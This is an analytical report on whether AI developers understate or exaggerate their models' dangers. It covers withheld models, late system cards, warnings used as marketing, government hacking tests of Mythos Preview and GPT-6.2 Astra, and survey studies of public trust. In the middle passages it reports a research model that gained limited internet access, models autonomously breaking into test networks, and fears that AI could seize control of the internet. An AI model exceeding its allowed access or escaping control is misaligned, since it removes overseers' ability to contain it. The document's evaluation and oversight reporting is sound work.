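A developer may have good reasons to keep a model internal. The model may be too expensive to offer to the public, or the developer may still be testing it or building safeguards. Anthropic first restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, and critics who want more testing before release have little reason to object to a delay of that kind. The delay becomes a problem if the developer lets the public or officials believe that its released models are the best it has. This matters especially when a model speeds up AI research, because it can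 help build its successor without being released.

### Disputed and missing system cards

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet. The first version of the system card stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI soon removed the sentence, TechCrunch reported, though the removal does not show that OpenAI thought it was false. The claim may have been defensible, because OpenAI's smaller reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5 on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. But "frontier" can refer to size, ability or novelty, and a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean that the model needed less scrutiny.

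A few weeks later, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had therefore decided both which models counted as frontier models and what it had to disclose about those that did not.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental, but people were already using the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August. According to that card, Grok 4 without safeguards did better than human experts on biology tests. People outside the company could use the model for six weeks before they could read xAI's assessment of that risk.

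A card published late is weaker evidence of understatement than a misleading one. The company may have run the tests on time and been slow to write them up, or it may not have run them at all. Neither is reassuring, but the company concealed a danger only if it knew of a worrying result and withheld it.

### Innocent explanations

AI has been changing faster than many experts expected, so an honest assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If independent researchers also underestimated the acceleration, a company's low estimate is not good evidence of bad faith. But the pace of change cannot explain why the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave different impressions,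 since they described the same models at the same time.

Weak tests explain more of the apparent understatement. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer, so METR could not measure Claude Mythos precisely. Developers have the same difficulty. Saying so openly, as Anthropic did in August, is not understatement, but treating the lack of a good test as evidence that a model is safe would be.

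Publishing a precise account of which weapon-making steps a model can help with would be useful to people who want to make weapons. Methods that speed up research are valuable to rivals, who could copy them and build dangerous models sooner. These are sensible reasons to withhold test questions and training methods, but weaker reasons to withhold a cut-off, an error margin or the words "roughly two".

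Stein-Perlman's examples of poor elicitation all lowered the scores, and so did the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a negative. Self-interest would produce this pattern, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous and sometimes less. But poor elicitation can only lower a score, even when the tester is honest, and critics looking for understatement will mostly find it. The evidence therefore supports the charge that developers have published conclusions their tests could not establish, and that some of their scores were too low, but it does not show that a developer knew a model was over a threshold and told the public it was not.

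### Developers that rated their models as more dangerous

Developers have repeatedly raised their own danger ratings, so they do not always play danger down. In May 2025 Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and applied stronger safeguards, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for them. In its August 2026 report it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

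In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability and added safeguards. This was a precaution, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since rated its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability. A rating that commits a developer to stronger safeguards is better evidence of candour than a warning that requires no action.

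## Are warnings about dangerous AI a form of advertising?

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation could keep up. Within the same two weeks, each company released its most powerful model yet and filed confidentially to go public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

The warnings intensified that autumn. On 8 September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Amodei thought it might take only six to 12 months before AI models "could be capable" of seizing control of the whole internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke about AI at the UN Security Council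 later that month. Both companies were still preparing to list their shares, and the Associated Press asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

### Danger as a sign of power

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction help sell AI, "intentional or not". "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", Serazio writes. The argument is that a trillion-dollar company needs investors to believe it sells something extraordinary, and few things sound more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

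The technology critic Paris Marx is less willing to assume good faith. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx says stories about rogue AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), Marx adds that such stories make products "appear far more capable than they are in practice".

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that draws on hype and spreads it. For example, a critic who says social media companies can control people's minds repeats roughly what those companies tell advertisers. Vinsel was writing about outside critics, but people now apply the idea to developers' warnings about their own products.

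A model's danger is weaker evidence of its usefulness than Serazio's joke suggests. A model that breaks into a system once in ten attempts could be very dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying, but few businesses would buy software that answered only one email in ten correctly. Some investors may miss this distinction. In hacking, though, the dangerous and valuable abilities are close, since companies pay for software that finds flaws in their code before criminals do.

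### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting existing dangers, such as armed forces using AI to kill people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the same complaint about weapons and data centres. Marx points to a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but not alerted the authorities, and the shooter reportedly planned the attack using a second account. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits over the shooting.

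Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 dealt with proven problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In 2023, technology executives signed open letters about losing control of AI and extinction. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

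This sequence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials might have started to worry about more powerful AI without any prompting from executives. The final AI Act also kept its rules on present uses such as hiring, although the EU has since postponed them. And some present harms are examples of what the companies warn about. The Associated Press lists uncontrolled hacking by AI agents among the problems that talk of extinction distracts from, but such incidents are also small cases of developers losing control of a system.

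Kayser-Bril also observes that tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence against their products and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, and takes this as a sign that AI companies have found a radically new strategy. But if frightening people is a good way to avoid regulation, it is odd that no earlier industry tried it. A simpler explanation is that many AI executives believe their own warnings.

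### Rules that favour large companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks, a venture capitalist who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

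A large AI developer may support a safety rule because it hurts smaller rivals more. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion and half the revenue of one with sales of $20 million. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to regulatory capture. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that have left AI in fewer hands and made it less transparent.

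Whether a proposal favours incumbents depends on its details. A rule that applies only above a high level of computing power, like the EU's, mostly exempts small developers. In his essay, Amodei asked the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which would burden Anthropic as much as anyone. But he also wanted the companies to agree to limit the rate of progress. This could make AI safer while protecting today's leaders from being overtaken, so it deserves more suspicion than the proposal for outside evaluators.

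People who call these warnings advertising have financial interests too. New rules could reduce the value of a venture capitalist's investments, just as a successful share sale would enrich Amodei, but neither fact shows who is right about the danger.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

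For the first, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, began warning the public about AI's dangers in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried.

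The survey does not quite show that outsiders are "just as" concerned. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it, and a 10% chance at some unstated date is a milder view than Amodei's fear of what could happen within a year. But the survey is still strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear.

Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and then raised the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. That is strong evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere. It is weaker evidence that the people who stayed are sincere, and Coxon's resignation was partly an accusation against them.

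The evidence about the leaders' past views is stronger. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while working outside the technology industry. In 2017, while employed at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that competing developers would need to cooperate on safety. In February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. None of these statements could have been an attempt to raise either company's share price, because neither had shares at the time.

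However, one of Alexander's own stories shows how a company can put a sincere fear to commercial use. Amodei hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, OpenAI's leaders included both people who feared AI and people who wanted to win, and the company's public statements could have served both groups.

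Events in 2026 mostly support Alexander's claim that the plots are dumb. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" and showed little interest in new regulation, so it was a poor time for a company to seek favourable rules. In June the government had already made Anthropic withdraw two models for a time. Serazio notes that AI is deeply unpopular with the public, and telling people that it may kill them seems unlikely to make it more popular. But the warnings did not stop either company from planning an enormous share sale, and people sometimes pursue bad strategies.

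The companies' less public statements also provide evidence against the theory that these warnings are a marketing plot. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much AI had sped up the company's research, whereas a company that wanted above all to look powerful would have had reason to emphasize the speedup.

Alexander's reply rebuts the claim that executives do not believe their warnings. It does not answer Serazio, who allows that the risks may be real and says that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". Someone who sincerely fears AI can still choose to say so when investors are listening, or present their own company as the careful one. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to do this just when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several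 years. That is a fair answer to the charge that it invented its position for the share sale, but the company could still have chosen when to stress that position.

### Why would a believer keep building?

The obvious objection to these warnings is that the people giving them are still developing AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that anyone who accepts the warnings will naturally wonder whether the developers are "some kind of death cult". Legum found no substantive sign in September that Anthropic was reining in its own development.

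Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives a reason why a developer who believes the warnings might keep building AI. SURA is the view that companies should "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause, but wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. Under that plan, the developers most concerned about safety would stay ahead of the rest. When they were close to superintelligence, they would stop and use their lead, perhaps two or six months, to make the technology safe. They would release it just before a more careless rival caught up.

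If this reasoning is sound, a company that keeps building is not necessarily lying about the danger. But Buterin points out that the plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, since both require the "good guys" to accelerate. It also has a company do what its investors would want anyway, at least until the final months. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a developer's sincerity from the fact that it is racing, and would learn much more from whether it gives up a lead.

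### GPT-2, an early withheld model

The argument over whether warnings about AI are advertising began before the current boom. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

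GPT-2 was much weaker than the models people now use every day, so the fear looks exaggerated for that model, though AI-written spam did become common later. Amodei helped create GPT-2, and Alexander describes him as constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. If that description is accurate, the episode was probably a sincere misjudgement as much as a stunt. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up little income by holding the model back.

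### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

A more recent case lets outsiders compare a warning with test results. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits.

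Sceptics objected that they had to take this on trust. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who said the model "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate it, and that it was unclear how much humans had helped. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved similar scores on several hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on major global problems, had covered the Mythos announcement in an alarming video. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities.

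Project Glasswing was also good marketing, even if Anthropic's warning was entirely accurate. It gave companies such as Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business access to an unreleased product, and several of them praised it publicly.

### What Epoch AI found

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group assessed Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find flaws separately from its claim that Mythos can exploit them, because these are different skills.

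To assess how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at this.

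Epoch AI also explained why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some of the tests were too easy to separate the two models. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Sceptics who relied on those testers' results were right about the early version but not the stronger one.

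The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The May figure means about 3.6 times as many flaws as before. But the organisations were also spending much more on looking for them. If they tripled their effort and found flaws in proportion, the better model would account for an improvement of only about 1.2 times:

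3.62 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.21.

The tripling is a made-up figure, and further searching usually brings diminishing returns, so the model's ability could explain more of the increase than this calculation suggests. The calculation shows only why a large rise in discoveries does not by itself prove a leap in ability.

Earlier AI tools were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program that moves data between computers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. However, this was an unusually hard test, because other tools had already checked curl and left few flaws to find. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview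 as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Anthropic's claim held up well for exploiting flaws, but a leap in finding them remained unproven. Readers of the April announcement would not have expected that difference.

### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement, which partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the company could check it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack,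 which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it finished 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI said it could not tell from this result whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. These samples are too small to rank the models precisely. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their results would differ by three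 or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each.

These results suggest that Anthropic was right about the ability but had less of a lead than the publicity implied. AISI had already estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both companies' models beat that trend.

By December the weakly defended networks were out of date as a test, so AISI built a harder one, called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers two new OpenAI models and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI reported in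 its accompanying blog post that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Twelve successes out of 12 is a strong result even for a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 only about 5% of the time. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test therefore didn't measure what a member of the public could do with the released version.

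Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless called the result "a major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It also told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The December tests were of a different company's model, so they cannot confirm what Anthropic said in April. But they do show that people who dismissed warnings about AI hacking as marketing were wrong about where the technology was going.

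### Telling promotion from candour

Since warnings are useful to sincere and insincere companies alike, a warning on its own is weak evidence of what a company believes. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to believe in the danger or not. Suppose also that a believer would warn the public 80% of the time and a non-believer, attracted by the publicity, 60% of the time. After hearing a warning, the observer should put the chance of belief at

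0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

Now suppose that 40% of believers, but only 5% of non-believers, would give up substantial income because of the danger. If a company does so, the chance that it is a believer rises from 50% to about 89%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 39%, because most believers wouldn't either. These numbers are invented, but they show why costly action is more informative than words, and why a company that takes no such action isn't necessarily acting in bad faith.

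AI developers have so far made only modest sacrifices in response to the dangers they warn about. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and launched a public model of the same class nine weeks later. It lost sales in the meantime but gained attention and influential customers. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It was responding to a specific failure, in which a research model had gained limited internet access. A pause long enough for a competitor to catch up would be much harder to explain as publicity.

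Predictions help if people can check them. Amodei's statement that models "could be capable" of taking over the internet has a deadline but no test for that capability. The NCSC, which has no shares to sell, gives a warning in *Cyber chief* that is somewhat easier to check. It expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. The record so far is mixed. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The warning may have been exaggerated, or the fixes may have prevented the attacks. Forecasters can leave less room for this kind of dispute by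 saying in advance what would count as a failed prediction.

A company that warns regulators of disaster while promising investors steady growth is probably misleading one of them. Anthropic does better, because it listed catastrophic risks in its share filing as well as in its essays. But such lists also protect the company legally, so the rest of the filing matters more. If Anthropic expects to slow down, its investors need to know how much revenue it would lose.

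Outside testing is the most useful check, because it can show whether the danger is real even when nobody can tell what the executives believe. AISI's results settled questions about Mythos Preview that months of argument about Anthropic's motives could not have. But testers depend on developers for early access to models, especially versions with the safeguards removed. A developer interested only in publicity could offer access when it expected a frightening and impressive result and refuse when it expected a dull one. Committing in advance to regular tests with guaranteed publication would prevent this.

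## How do developers' claims shape what the public and lawmakers believe?

Most people have opinions about AI systems they have never tested. Voters and legislators rely largely on what companies and journalists tell them, and may support or oppose rules on that basis.

Misleading descriptions of AI could cause the public and lawmakers to misjudge how dangerous it is, worry about the wrong dangers, or blame the wrong party when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied all three effects, mostly by showing people a text or video and asking for their opinions immediately afterwards.

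### How dangerous AI seems

Critics often object to language that makes software sound human because they expect it to inflate what people think the software can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans recruited online in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the texts into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

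The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI and confidence in safety testing. The data favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where the data favoured no difference on seven measures and were inconclusive on most of the others.

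Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, their opinion of AI's effect on society was clearly worse. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading and did not compare the change with changes in the other groups.

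This suggests that the claims a text contains about AI affect readers more than how human it makes the software sound. However, the edited texts differed only in how human the systems sounded, so the experiment did not test what happens when a developer exaggerates or plays down a system's abilities. It also covered only a single sitting, and small effects might build up over years of reading.

A short video that presents language models as companions can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, divided 470 Americans into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the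 models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people.

People who watched the video about tools trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), and were more confident of getting models to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 against 4.70). A modest word like "tool" therefore doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

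After watching a video, some participants may have repeated its claims without believing them. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, argues that people who call a chatbot conscious in a survey may only be giving the answer that seems expected. Peters also uses the term "strategic pretence" for companies implying that their chatbots are conscious without believing it. The owner of Replika, a companion chatbot, markets it as an "empathetic friend" but states on a help page that it "is not a sentient being".

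### Which dangers people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

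In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the rise was similar, at 0.25 points, but the result was less certain when the question used a ten-point scale.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Such a drop would support the critics, but the larger third experiment found no such effect. Its participants also rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

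These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger leaves less for another. They are less informative about institutions. A parliamentary committee has limited time and could spend it on extinction even if its members remained just as worried about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's argument that existential risk distracted the European Commission was about officials, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted it.

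### Who people blame

A company might escape blame by making its software sound like an independent person, as Air Canada seemed to do when it denied responsibility for its chatbot. Joo tested this idea in 2022 (*It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 2024). In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the system was called Tony, made intentional decisions and liked to play guitar, while the others read about an unnamed AI. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the company and three other parties.

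Giving the system a personality raised the AI's share from about 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. The evidence for the company's drop is weak. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, but used a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in one direction, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). A standard two-tailed test would have given p = 0.09, which researchers do not usually count as significant.

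The scoring method also matters. When the shares must add up to 100%, people can't blame the AI more without blaming somebody else less. In an earlier experiment, Joo had 163 people rate each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. A human-like description again increased blame for the AI, from 2.4 to 3.0, but without reducing blame for the company. The company's rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0, though this could be chance.

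Few companies describe their products as vividly as Joo described Tony. Hou and colleagues used more realistic texts and asked people to rank how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were for various harms. Human-like wording did not noticeably change the rankings.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people tended to hold developers responsible even when they thought the AI was the main cause of harm. Participants also judged a developer that never tested its system about as harshly as one that ignored its test results for profit. If the public generally thinks this way, a company that avoids finding out about a danger will not look much better than one that knows about it and does nothing.

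### When people learn that a claim was false

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla ran an experiment with a fictional health insurer to test how customers react after discovering AI washing. Participants first read the insurer's claim that it did or did not use AI, then learned whether it had used AI to calculate their disappointing coverage. They rated their attitude to the company, likelihood of renewing and sense of betrayal on seven-point scales.

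| What the company claimed and did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Claimed to use AI but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Denied using AI but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Denied using AI and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared companies that had made the same claim. Attitudes were 1.27 points worse when a company falsely denied using AI than when its denial was true, a difference of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.97). The effect on renewal was also large (d = 0.78). Among companies that claimed to use AI, lying made no significant difference to attitudes or renewal. The researchers concluded that hiding the use of AI may damage a company more than exaggerating it.

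Comparing companies whose actual use of AI was the same changes the conclusion, because by that measure exaggeration did more damage than denial. Among companies that did not use AI, falsely claiming to use it lowered attitudes by 0.95 points, from 3.39 to 2.44. Among those that did use it, falsely denying it lowered attitudes by 0.37 points, from 2.49 to 2.12.

The two comparisons disagree because participants disliked the use of AI itself, rating an insurer that was honest about using AI 0.90 points below one that was honest about not using it. The 1.27-point effect therefore includes dislike of both the lie and the use of AI. The second comparison may also be skewed, by dislike of hearing a company claim to use AI. The experiment shows that people react badly to some false claims about AI, but not which kind is worse.

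All the participants learned the truth, but real customers often do not. Delphia's clients, for example, could not tell whether the AI it advertised existed. A company that expects to keep the truth hidden has less to fear than these results suggest.

### Do people trust AI companies?

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, describes a May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks. The other 87% did not necessarily think the companies were hiding something, because some may have had no opinion. Twelve percent considered the companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy, while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. The most popular favourable statement, that the companies make information easier to access,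 had only 31% agreement.

The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters also do not trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

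The companies' claims probably explain only part of this distrust. In March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, so few of them can have been reacting to its statements. Trust in ChatGPT also varies widely between countries. The share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it was 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada, although OpenAI offers much the same product in all three.

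Poll results on the size of the risk from AI depend heavily on the question. In Morning Consult's May survey, 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Several AI developers issued alarming warnings between the two polls, but the difference does not show that the warnings changed people's minds, because people can be concerned about a threat without believing that it is a real risk.

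Respondents to the September poll were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, generally preferred public oversight to self-regulation and put safety ahead of innovation. Its December 2025 survey experiment did not vary what companies claimed, so the results do not show whether developers' claims influenced these preferences.

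### Do exaggerations make people ignore true warnings?

In theory, a listener who knows that a company exaggerates should pay less attention to its warnings. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. They expect an honest company to issue a warning 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. After a warning, they should put the chance of danger at

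(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

Now suppose the company has exaggerated so often that people expect a warning 60% of the time even when the model is safe. The same warning would raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous to only about 27%. If the model is dangerous, the earlier exaggerations will have left the public less prepared.

Real people may not discount this much. In Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment on withheld information, many receivers were too trusting even though they knew senders could hide bad news. The alarming articles that Hou and colleagues used in 2026 also changed readers' opinions, after several years of hype about AI. But the researchers did not first show participants an exaggeration from the same source, so they did not test whether a company that has lost its credibility can still warn people effectively.

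The polls cannot settle this either, because they do not follow the same people from an exaggerated claim to a later warning. A direct test would show participants several claims by one company, reveal that some were false, and then measure how they responded to a true warning. It would also need to measure the effects of false promises and false alarms separately. Someone let down by a chatbot might dismiss a warning about hacking as more sales talk, or might decide that a company that exaggerates its product's benefits would also hide its dangers.

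### What senators took from industry witnesses

Legislators also depend on others to describe AI to them, and companies can do so directly. Leach analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages into themes and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success serves the national interest.

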